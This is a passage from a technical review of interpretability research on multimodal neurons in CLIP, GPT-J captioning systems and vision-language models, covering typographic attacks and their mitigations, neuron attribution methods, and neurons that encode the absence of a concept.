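Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. The researchers chose some texts based on what they had learned about single neurons, such as a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. They found other effective texts, such as "pizza" and "rifle", by trying the names of ImageNet classes. The attacks therefore show that CLIP's answers depend heavily on text, but not that one multimodal neuron is responsible each time.

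Later models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, on which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the Stroop test from psychology, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP chose the correct description of the word for 97.8% of such images, but the correct description of the ink for only about 20%. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, scored 100% for the word and about 5% for the ink. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonwords, CLIP chose the right ink colour about 78% of the time. The nonwords had the same font, size and position as the words, so most of the interference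 comes from the words being recognisable.

Researchers have traced how printed text in an image reaches the output in the transformer version of CLIP. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own way of choosing which tokens to take information from and its own matrix for transforming that information. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the printed word from the class token after each layer. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on words was low in the early layers, jumped in the second half and ended above 99%.

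Hufe and colleagues then looked for heads that attend unusually strongly to patches containing text, and stopped some of them, at most about 10% of the heads in any model, from adding anything to the class token. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1 point. On other datasets, the gain on images with misleading text reached 31 points, though one model lost 1.7 points on ordinary photographs of aircraft.

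In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion without labelled data. They broke down each head's output into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and found that many heads had mostly text features or mostly object features. Turning the text heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five versions of CLIP. Both interventions act on the heads that carry information to the class token, so they do not show whether neurons at the patches recognise the letters first.

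### How a transformer neuron affects CLIP's output

Attention heads also matter for understanding ordinary neurons in this version of CLIP. As in any vision transformer, neuron $k$ has an activation $a_k(p)$ at each token $p$, and its MLP adds $a_k(p)\,v_k$ to that token. CLIP computes its output by multiplying the final class token by a matrix $P$. The neuron's direct effect on the output is therefore

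$$P\,a_k(\text{class})\,v_k$$

This leaves out everything the neuron does at the image patches, because those tokens are not part of the output. Even at the class token, the neurons' direct effects barely change between images. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) showed this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* by replacing the direct effects of all MLPs with their averages over many images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 1 to 3 points, for example from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B-16. Almost all the direct effects that differ between images come from the last four attention layers. The experiment does not explain why training produces this difference between MLPs and attention layers.

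Ablation measures a neuron's effect through every route to the output. But some neurons have substitutes, and later layers may also compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this self-repair in language models, where disabling some attention heads increased the effect of others.

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) therefore measured a route between these two extremes. They followed a neuron's contribution through one later attention head and from there straight to the output. Head $h$ in layer $m$ adds to the class token a weighted sum of the tokens $z_p$ that enter the layer:

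$$\sum_p \alpha^{m,h}(p)\,W^{m,h}\,z_p$$

The weight $\alpha^{m,h}(p)$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the class token to token $p$, and $W^{m,h}$ is the head's matrix. Each $z_p$ is a running sum of what earlier layers have added, so it contains the neuron's contribution $a_k(p)\,v_k$. Putting that contribution in place of $z_p$, multiplying by $P$ and adding up all heads in all layers after the neuron's own layer $\ell$ gives the second-order effect:

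$$\phi_k(I) = \sum_{m>\ell}\,\sum_h\,\sum_p \underbrace{a_k(p)\,\alpha^{m,h}(p)}_{\text{depends on the image}}\;\underbrace{P\,W^{m,h}\,v_k}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The first factor is a number that is large only where the neuron is active and the head is attending. The second is a vector in the space that images and texts share, and it gives the direction in which the neuron, through that head, moves CLIP's description of the image. The formula omits layer normalisation, though the experiments included it. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses neurons that work by changing where a head attends.

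In a made-up example, a neuron has an activation of 2 at one patch and reaches the output through two heads, whose fixed vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the heads give that patch attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the second-order effect is (0.6, 0.2). If the weights in another image are 0.1 and 0.3, the same activation gives (0.2, 0.6). One neuron can thus move the output in different directions, depending on how much attention each head gives the patch.

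In practice, one direction is often enough. Gandelsman and colleagues studied ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, and approximated each neuron's effect as

$$\phi_k(I) \approx x_k(I)\,r_k + b_k$$

where $r_k$ is a fixed direction, $x_k(I)$ a number that depends on the image, and $b_k$ the average effect. The direction is the first principal component, the one along which the neuron's largest effects vary most. Using this approximation for every neuron in a layer hardly changed the model's accuracy on ImageNet.

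The effects were concentrated in layers 8 to 10, just before and among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Averaging out each neuron's effect on the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly, but doing so on the other images made little difference.

For layer 9, the researchers compared second-order effects with indirect effects, which they measured by ablation:

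| Effect of layer 9's neurons | ImageNet accuracy after averaging it out | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in the second row to self-repair. When they average out second-order effects, they change only the final sum, so later layers cannot compensate. But this method may also overstate how much the neurons matter. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like self-repair in language models is mostly a fixed opposition that exists before any ablation. If CLIP has similar opposition, it is part of a neuron's influence that the second-order effect leaves out.

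The 48.2% also means a single direction misses about half of the variation. That half evidently matters little for distinguishing ImageNet classes, but it could matter for other tasks.

### Describing a neuron's effect in words

Because $r_k$ lies in the space that images and texts share, CLIP's text encoder can help to describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote each direction as a weighted sum of text vectors:

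$$r_k \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

A search algorithm selects up to 128 texts from a large pool and sets every other weight $\gamma_j$ to zero. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. These are the four strongest terms for neuron 391 in layer 9:

| Pool | Positive terms | Negative term |
|---|---|---|
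| Common words | woodworking, cedar, heirloom | swelling |
| Image descriptions | a traditional wooden sled, a wooden cutting board, beach accessories | a syringe and a surgical mask |

The positive terms suggest a neuron for wooden objects. The negative terms are harder to interpret. They may only cancel unwanted parts of the positive terms' vectors, so they do not show that pictures of syringes suppress the neuron. For example, if the text vector for "cedar" were (0.8, 0.6), the vector for "swelling" were (0, 1), and the neuron's direction were (1, 0), the best description would be 1.25 × cedar − 0.75 × swelling, even though the neuron's direction is orthogonal to the vector for "swelling".

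The signs can also reverse between pools. For neuron 974, "runners" and "races" have positive weights in the word list and "dolphin" has a negative one, but in the image descriptions a photograph of a race has a negative weight and a hammerhead shark has a positive one. This is probably because a principal component defines a line but not which end of it is positive. The signs therefore show which terms lie on opposite sides, but not which side makes the neuron more active.

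Many of the descriptions combine unrelated things. One neuron's list includes "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images show boats and cars. The researchers used such overlaps to test the descriptions. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, they collected words from neurons that help to separate the two classes, and had an image generator draw dogs together with the things those words name. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 for words from random neurons and 3.3 for words chosen only for their similarity to the difference between the two classes. In four other tasks, the method succeeded only 5 to 8 times in 100, but still did better than every alternative. The word lists therefore contain information about CLIP's mistakes, although any one word may be a poor guide.

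Bu and Gandelsman (2025) applied the idea to the ResNet version of CLIP in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. The neurons in its last convolutional layer, where Goh and colleagues found the Spider-Man neuron, feed into a single attention layer that produces the output. Giving each neuron one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Giving each neuron-head pair its own direction restored it to 70.7%, which is consistent with different attention heads carrying different parts of a neuron's contribution.

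A neuron-head pair can also be more specific than the neuron alone. The main words for neuron 624 are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Its contribution through head 21 weights "butterfly" more strongly and "roses" negatively, and is largest for images of clothing with butterflies on it. But some pairs still respond to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies learned directions in CLIP instead, and finds that they are more specific to one concept than its neurons are.

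### Concepts or things that occur together

A neuron that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, comics and the written word "spider" seems to encode the idea of Spider-Man, but it might only track what tends to appear with the same captions, since these images and words also occur together on the internet. Goh and colleagues prefer to call such neurons topic features. A neuron for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast, and one for Hitler responds weakly to German food. OpenAI reports more harmful associations, including a Middle East neuron linked to terrorism.

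Co-occurrence does not fully explain which things a neuron responds to. Trump and Pence appear together in many news photographs, yet the Trump neuron responds much more strongly to Trump than to Pence. Some neurons respond to things that share neither a meaning nor a topic. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that similar spelling is the reason, though Goh and colleagues do not rule out coincidence.

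*Language-biased image classification* (Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP represents written words and pictures in the same way. The researchers printed words on photographs and recorded how often CLIP's label changed. For broad categories such as "animal", the label changed on 93% of images when the printed word was one of the possible answers. In people, a word interferes more when its meaning is close to the picture's, but this closeness made no difference in CLIP. Lemesle and colleagues conclude that the image encoder represents the meaning of words separately from that of pictures.

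This is a serious objection to describing the whole encoder in terms of shared concepts, and it fits the later finding that CLIP largely processes text and objects in different attention heads. It is weaker evidence about single neurons, because the experiment used a transformer while the Spider-Man neuron is in a ResNet, and because a few neurons could respond to both words and pictures even if most of the representation separates them.

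Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much CLIP depends on combinations in its training data. They counted how often pairs of words appeared together in 400 million captions, compared with what chance would predict. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with something else. CLIP's accuracy in recognising the object was 14 percentage points higher in the 5% of pictures with the most common pairings by this measure than in the 5% with the least common. Accuracy also fell when a real photograph had a small picture of a rarely paired object pasted into it.

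However, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested combinations of objects that never appeared together in the training data. How often each object appeared in that data predicted how well CLIP handled the new combinations. A model that had learned only whole combinations could not have applied what it had learned to these new ones.

These results support calling the neurons topic detectors, which respond most strongly to one subject but also to others that often appear with it. They don't establish this for any particular neuron, because both 2025 studies measured CLIP's answers and neither compared a neuron's activations with CLIP's training captions. One could make that comparison using pairs of people who look alike but appear in different news stories, and pairs who look different but always appear together.

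## Neurons that turn images into words in a text-only transformer

CLIP's training directly rewards features that connect images with text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in a language model that received no images until after its training.

The model is part of a captioning system that Merullo and colleagues built in 2022. An image encoder called BEIT, which was trained on images without any text, turns a photograph into 196 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A linear layer converts each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size that the language model GPT-J uses for text. GPT-J then processes the 196 image tokens and the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption. Merullo and colleagues trained only the linear layer and kept BEIT and GPT-J frozen.

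This makes it possible to test where image content becomes language. The linear layer has only about 4.2 million weights, compared with GPT-J's six billion. If the layer's output already resembles words that fit the picture, the layer does the translating. Otherwise, GPT-J must do it with weights learned from text alone. CLIP would be a poor encoder for this test because captions have already shaped its features. Schwettmann and colleagues compare the set-up to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

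### Finding the neurons behind a caption word

To choose the next word, GPT-J computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun of the caption, $c$, because earlier words influence it least. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron $k$ at each image patch $p$ had contributed to the noun's logit, $y_c$:

$$g_{k,c}(p) = z_k(p)\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_k(p)}$$

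A neuron's score is its pre-activation $z_k(p)$ times the slope, which is the change in the logit per unit of pre-activation. A pre-activation of 2 and a slope of 0.01 give a score of 0.02, close to the highest scores in the published examples. GELU turns a pre-activation of zero into an activation of zero, so the score is a linear estimate of how much ablating the neuron would change the logit. One backward pass gives the slopes for all of GPT-J's neurons, 16,384 in each of 28 layers.

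The estimate can be wrong even if we ignore the effects of later layers. At a pre-activation of −1, GELU outputs −0.16, but multiplying −1 by GELU's slope there gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. At a pre-activation of 2, the estimate is about 11% too high. The estimate therefore ranks strongly active neurons more reliably than inactive ones.

The next step is to find out which words a neuron promotes. As in any transformer, an active neuron adds a multiple of its fixed output vector $v_k$ to the residual stream. GPT-J's final matrix, $U$, converts the residual stream into logits, so Schwettmann and colleagues applied it directly to the vector:

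$$\text{word probabilities for neuron } k = \mathrm{softmax}(U v_k)$$

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, the most probable words include "horses", "racing" and "ponies". This approximation ignores whatever later layers do to the vector, and it often produces word fragments or punctuation. The researchers therefore called a neuron interpretable only if at least seven of its top ten entries were English words of three or more letters. About half the high-scoring neurons met this criterion.

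Finally, they mapped where in the photograph each neuron was active, much as Network Dissection does, and kept the regions above the 95th percentile.

### Projected tokens, active regions and ablation

The experiments used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and outlined objects. To test the linear layer, Schwettmann and colleagues found the five vocabulary entries nearest to each projected image token, and did the same for random vectors. For one patch in a photograph of a snowboarder, the nearest entries included "heels", "merits" and "flames". The table compares these words, and the words that high-scoring neurons promote, with the photographs. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits an image, and the BERTScores compare each text with captions people wrote.

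| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.329 |
| Words nearest to projected image tokens | 19.17 | 0.329 |
| Neurons' words, paired with the wrong photographs | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Neurons' words, paired with the right photographs | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |

By this test, the projected tokens are no more meaningful than random vectors. But the neurons' words fit their own photographs better than other photographs. Their CLIPScore is about 90% of the way from the score for mismatched words to the score for full captions. The gain on BERTScore is much smaller, though the researchers did not expect lists of words to score as well as sentences on that measure.

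In all 12 object categories tested, the neurons' active regions also overlapped the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. The amount of overlap varied widely. In eight published examples, the combined map of the top neurons had an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.13 and 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. A separate test on ten ImageNet classes found that the neurons chosen for a class were more active on new images of that class than on images of the other classes.

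For the ablation test, the researchers removed neurons in order of their scores. Removing 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while removing as many random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. One photograph shows how the captions changed:

| Neurons removed | Highest-scoring | Highest-scoring and interpretable | Random |
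|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 800 | a man in a kayak | a surfer riding a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 3,200 | a girl in a red dress | a girl in a red dress | a man surfing on a wave |

The researchers selected the neurons for their estimated effect on that noun, so the 80% drop confirms that the estimate works but not that the neurons matter only for the noun's concept. In the published lists for seven photographs, a neuron whose top entries include "lihood" and "Advertisements" appears for five, so some high-scoring neurons probably have a more general function. The captions are better evidence about content, because they stay grammatical and often move to something related before losing the subject altogether. In another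 example, a dog and a cat became a lion and a zebra.

The choice of noun also limits which neurons the method can find. GPT-J described the snowboarder as "a person jumping on the ice", so the scores for that photograph are for the word "person" and may miss neurons for snow or snowboards. If the caption names the wrong object, the method finds the neurons that led to the wrong word.

### Whether the model reuses its text neurons

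GPT-J's weights never changed, so the horse neuron must have promoted horse-related words before the model received any images. The linear layer learned to produce vectors that activate this neuron. This is good evidence that image captioning can use output weights learned from text. It is weaker evidence that the neuron has the same role for text as for images, because Schwettmann and colleagues did not report whether text about horses also activates it.

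Later work suggests that the reuse is only partial. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) compared the neurons that contribute most when a model receives an entity as text with those that contribute most when it receives one as an image. The overlap was only around 0.3 in Qwen-VL and was also low in LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model.

Timing may be part of the reason. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) tested 14 vision-language models on factual questions and found that 11 recalled facts less well from images than their original language models did from text. In the models whose recall dropped most, a representation of the pictured entity formed too late for the layers that normally retrieve facts about it. The better models formed it early enough for those layers to use. Copying the entity's representation from the original language model into a weaker vision-language model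 improved its recall, which supports this explanation.

### Multimodal neurons in later models

Other researchers have found neurons that link images and words in models whose language half did train on images, but the layers in which they find them depend on the method. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, studied LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP. Their score needs no slopes. It multiplies a neuron's activation at the last token, just before the model produces word $t$, by the amount its output vector adds to that word's logit:

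$$s_{k,t} = a_k(\text{last})\,(U v_k)_t$$

Most of the neurons Pan and colleagues found were in the higher layers, whereas most of those Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The two scores measure different stages. Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons at the image patches and included effects that pass through later layers, while Pan and colleagues counted only direct effects at the point where the model outputs the word. The words of Pan and colleagues' neurons matched the caption's nouns more closely, partly because their formula favours neurons that promote the noun.

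Their editing experiment is more convincing. They changed the output vectors of LLaVA's top neurons for "bird" to promote "cat" instead. The model then described a bird on a beach as a cat, and did the same for a bird in another photograph. Its caption for a river without birds stayed the same.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared both scores with their own method on MiniGPT-4. They digitally removed an object from a photograph, looked for neurons whose activations changed, and kept those that also affected the object's name in the caption. They then added noise to equal numbers of neurons from each method, using 90 photographs of 30 kinds of object:

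| Method | Where most neurons were | Captions that lost the target object | Captions that kept other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Earlier layers | 74.6% | 37.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | Final layer | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Sato and Takagi | Middle to later layers | 77.1% | 69.6% |

Schwettmann and colleagues' score therefore selected neurons that were far from specific to one object in this model. When Sato and Takagi added noise to the neurons for "bear", the caption became a string of Rs. The test is unfair to Pan and colleagues' score, though, because the noise was added at the image tokens. Noise added there in the final layer cannot reach the caption, since no attention layer remains to carry it.

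A large effect from ablating neurons, such as broken captions, may mean that the neurons keep the language model working rather than that they carry a concept. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking just four neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model can make it produce repetitive or empty text. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, masking important neurons shared between tasks did much more damage than masking random sets of the same size. The number of masked neurons therefore doesn't explain the damage, but the shared neurons could still have a general role in producing text.

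Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, recorded all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model on 23,000 images with descriptions. For each neuron, they examined the 50 examples that activated it most. In about 5.5% of neurons, more than 80% of these examples produced high activations on both image and text tokens. One such neuron responded to doughnuts and to the word for them. Another 5.4% of neurons responded mainly to image tokens and 14.2% mainly to text, but most did not fit clearly into any category. The neurons that responded to both were more common in high layers. Descriptions written by GPT-4o predicted their activations poorly, with an average correlation of 0.235, so it is often unclear which concept such a neuron responds to in both images and text.

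### Where image content becomes readable

The claim that translation happens inside the transformer has had mixed support. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, repeated the nearest-word test on a LLaVA model built on Qwen2.5-3B. At the input, the nearest words were unrelated to the image patches. At the output, the model's predictions at the same positions were often related to them, such as "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model through a linear layer. They used sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma's text activations to find where in the model image tokens began to activate features whose descriptions fitted the picture. This was mainly around layer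 18 of 26, considerably later than the layers Schwettmann and colleagues identified in GPT-J.

Two studies from 2026 found meaning in much earlier layers. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took Gemma 3's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and synthesised an image whose vector pointed in the same direction. Even when they matched the vectors at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half the animals and about 70% of the seasons when given the category as a hint. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. These figures are a lower bound, because a failure could mean only that the search did not find a suitable image. Because the images were built to match the words, the results do not show how closely ordinary photographs match them.

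In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) challenge the nearest-word test because it uses vocabulary entries, which are words without context, while the vectors inside a language model represent words in sentences. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the vectors from several layers, and looked for the stored vectors most similar to each image token. GPT-5 counted a token as interpretable if any of the top five words fitted the patch, the wider image or a related idea. Across 15 models, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with this method, compared with 32% for the nearest-word test and 24% for a method that applies the model's output matrix.

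The image tokens were interpretable even at the input, where they most resembled text vectors from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This could explain the earlier negative results. Kim and colleagues compared input tokens with isolated words, and Venhoff and colleagues compared each layer's image tokens with text features from the same layer. Both comparisons would miss an input token that resembles text from several layers later.

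Nine of the 15 models had frozen encoders and language models, and three of those used DINO-v2, an encoder trained without text, like BEIT. The image tokens in these three models were also consistently interpretable, and replacing the usual three-layer connector with a linear one made little difference. Most current systems use encoders trained with captions (Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars, 2026, *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens*), so the DINO-v2 models are the closest match to the original experiment. Results also depended on the language model. Even the nearest-word test found 34% to 62% of tokens interpretable at the input and beyond in models built on OLMo, but under 20% in those built on Qwen2.

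GPT-J is therefore no longer good evidence that projected image tokens lack readable meaning. Ablation and editing experiments still provide evidence that neurons inside the model help turn these tokens into caption words. The two findings are compatible, because an image token that enters the model already resembling text from layer 8 could activate neurons in nearby layers that promote the matching words. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the meanings they read from the tokens affect the model's output, so this link remains a hypothesis.

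## Neurons suppressed by a concept, and so active in its absence

Researchers usually name neurons after what activates them, as in "curve detector" or "Spider-Man neuron". But layers also contain many negative weights, and some neurons are most active when a particular thing is missing from the image. These neurons are easy to mislabel because the missing thing doesn't appear in a gallery of the images that activate them most.

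### Labels that contain "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wanted more precise labels than Network Dissection's single concepts. Their program builds a neuron's mask in the same way, from the top 0.5% of activations, but compares it with formulas that join concepts by AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all. The program therefore starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. These are some of the scores for neuron 483, in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to name places:

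| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

According to this formula, the neuron is active on water that is not blue. But the last step adds only 0.01, and the paper reports an IoU of 0.13 for the same formula elsewhere.

Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some NOT clauses narrow a label that would otherwise be too broad. For example, Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for this neuron includes many kinds of sports ground but excludes football fields and railings, and its IoU is 0.17.

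Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas that combined related concepts, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Another 28 responded to a visual pattern that had no label of its own. One, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seems to detect vertical rails. The other ten had formulas of the form "A and not B", like neuron 483.

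The NOT in these formulas means only that two regions do not overlap. If a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels, water or river covers 300, and they share 50, the IoU is 50/350, or 0.14. If 60 of the water pixels outside the mask are blue, and none of those inside it are, adding "AND NOT blue" removes those 60 from the concept and raises the IoU to 50/290, or 0.17. The mask would be the same whether blue lowers the neuron's pre-activation through negative weights or the neuron responds to the green and brown of murky water, which blue water lacks.

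One experiment in the paper comes closer to a test. Neuron 483 contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, several classifiers changed their answer to "grotto". The result still fits both explanations, because recolouring the water removes the old colour and adds a new one. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the section had examples of this kind but no large-scale measurements. Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on such formulas as proof of cause and effect.

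### How a neuron encodes an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define suppression by what happens when a concept enters the image. Suppose that someone could add concept $c$ to image $x$ and leave everything else the same. Neuron $k$, with output $f_k$, encodes the absence of $c$ in that image if

$$f_k(x \text{ with } c) < f_k(x \text{ without } c)$$

A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way. It usually has a name, such as "dog snout", but does not need one.

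A neuron needs two things to encode an absence in this way. One is a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and the other is a source of positive input. Take a neuron that receives input from a detector for A and a detector for B:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(A - 0.8B)$$

| A | B | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
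| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The neuron is strongly active only if A is present and B is absent. The absence of B is not enough, as the first row shows, because a negative weight can only reduce activity. The positive input could instead come from the bias. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.8B)$ has an activation of 1 when B is absent and 0.2 when it is present. Hesse and colleagues also mention an average over the previous layer as a possible source of this input.

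B lowers the activation only when A is present. When A is absent, the neuron outputs zero with or without B, and the suppression is visible only in the pre-activation. This is a problem for Linear Explanations, which fits a neuron's whole range of activations. Hesse and colleagues note that it uses values taken after ReLU, where an input that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that merely fails to excite it.

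"Absence" has another meaning in some work on models that take both images and text. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, found neurons with a distinctive pattern of activity when a word in the text has no counterpart in the image. Those neurons indicate a mismatch between two inputs, which differs from a concept in the image lowering a neuron's activation.

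### A motion detector and a green pixel

Fruit flies have neurons that rightward motion excites and leftward motion inhibits. An approaching predator looms larger in the fly's view and so produces motion in several directions at once, which the subtraction helps to distinguish from something simply moving right. Hesse and colleagues built a tiny convolutional network on this principle. From two consecutive video frames, its first layer detects left-to-right motion, $L$, and right-to-left motion, $R$. The two outputs are

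$$y_1 = L - R, \qquad y_2 = \frac{L + R}{2}$$

If $L = 1$ and $R = 0$, the outputs are 1 and 0.5. If both motions occur ($L = R = 1$), the outputs are 0 and 1. The larger output therefore shows which kind of sequence the network received, and the first output encodes the absence of right-to-left motion.

The researchers set these weights by hand, so the example proves only that a network can encode an absence. To see whether one would learn to, they made 20,000 images that each contained 8 to 12 pixels coloured with random mixtures of red and blue. Half the images also had one green pixel. A network with two layers, each of two neurons, learned to tell the images with a green pixel from those without. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" has a positive weight from a neuron that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green, the same arrangement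 as A and B above. Adding a green pixel lowered that output's average value from 0.22 to −0.11.

Training did not always succeed, and Hesse and colleagues report the best of five attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how readily networks find this solution. Training also produced a negative weight with no obvious purpose, through which red and blue pixels lower the output for "green pixel" although they are equally common in both kinds of image. A neuron can thus encode an absence that is of no use to the network.

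### Why standard methods miss absences

An image that maximises $A - 0.8B$ contains A and no B, so top-activating images and feature visualisation will suggest that the neuron detects A. In the motion network, the patch that most activates the first output shows only left-to-right movement.

Attribution methods have a similar blind spot. They divide the credit for an output among the pixels or other inputs that produced it. Hesse and colleagues use one called Integrated Gradients, which starts from a black image, fades in the real one, and adds up the effect of each input $x_i$ along the way:

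$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the neuron in the table, when A is present and B is absent, the formula gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, because it multiplies B's effect by an input of zero. When both are present, the scores are 1 and −0.8. B's influence therefore appears only in images that contain B. But researchers usually compute the attribution for the class an image belongs to, and images of a class seldom contain the things that count as evidence against it, so the attribution seldom shows them.

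Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each method. Feature visualisation through minimisation finds the input that makes the pre-activation as low as possible, either by optimising an image or by ranking patches from real photographs. Non-target attribution computes the score for one class on images from other classes and finds regions with negative values. Both changes identify right-to-left movement as what lowers the first output of the motion network, and both identify the green pixel in the trained network.

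Neither calculation is new. *Feature Visualization* already included images that minimise a neuron's activation, and some attacks that fool classifiers compute the gradient for a class other than the correct one. Hesse and colleagues add the idea that the result describes part of a neuron's function, and that researchers should use it alongside the usual methods. A related technique finds the smallest swap between two images that changes the classifier's answer. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

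Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, since each image could need a separate map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Finding the ten patches that activate a neuron least, and computing maps only for the photographs they come from, takes less. In a ResNet-50, the negative attribution on those photographs averaged 178, compared with 112 on random ones. Because the average on random photographs is also high, a negative region is only tentative evidence of a suppressive feature. Random photographs may contain such features too, but Integrated Gradients is also noisy.

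### Suppressive patches in ImageNet classifiers

To look for encoded absences in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took every neuron in the last layer before the classification stage of three networks. They found the 100 photographs that activated each neuron most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the neuron most or least, or an example of a concept that Mu and Andreas's method had put after NOT in the neuron's formula. The table shows the average activation across all neurons:

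| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

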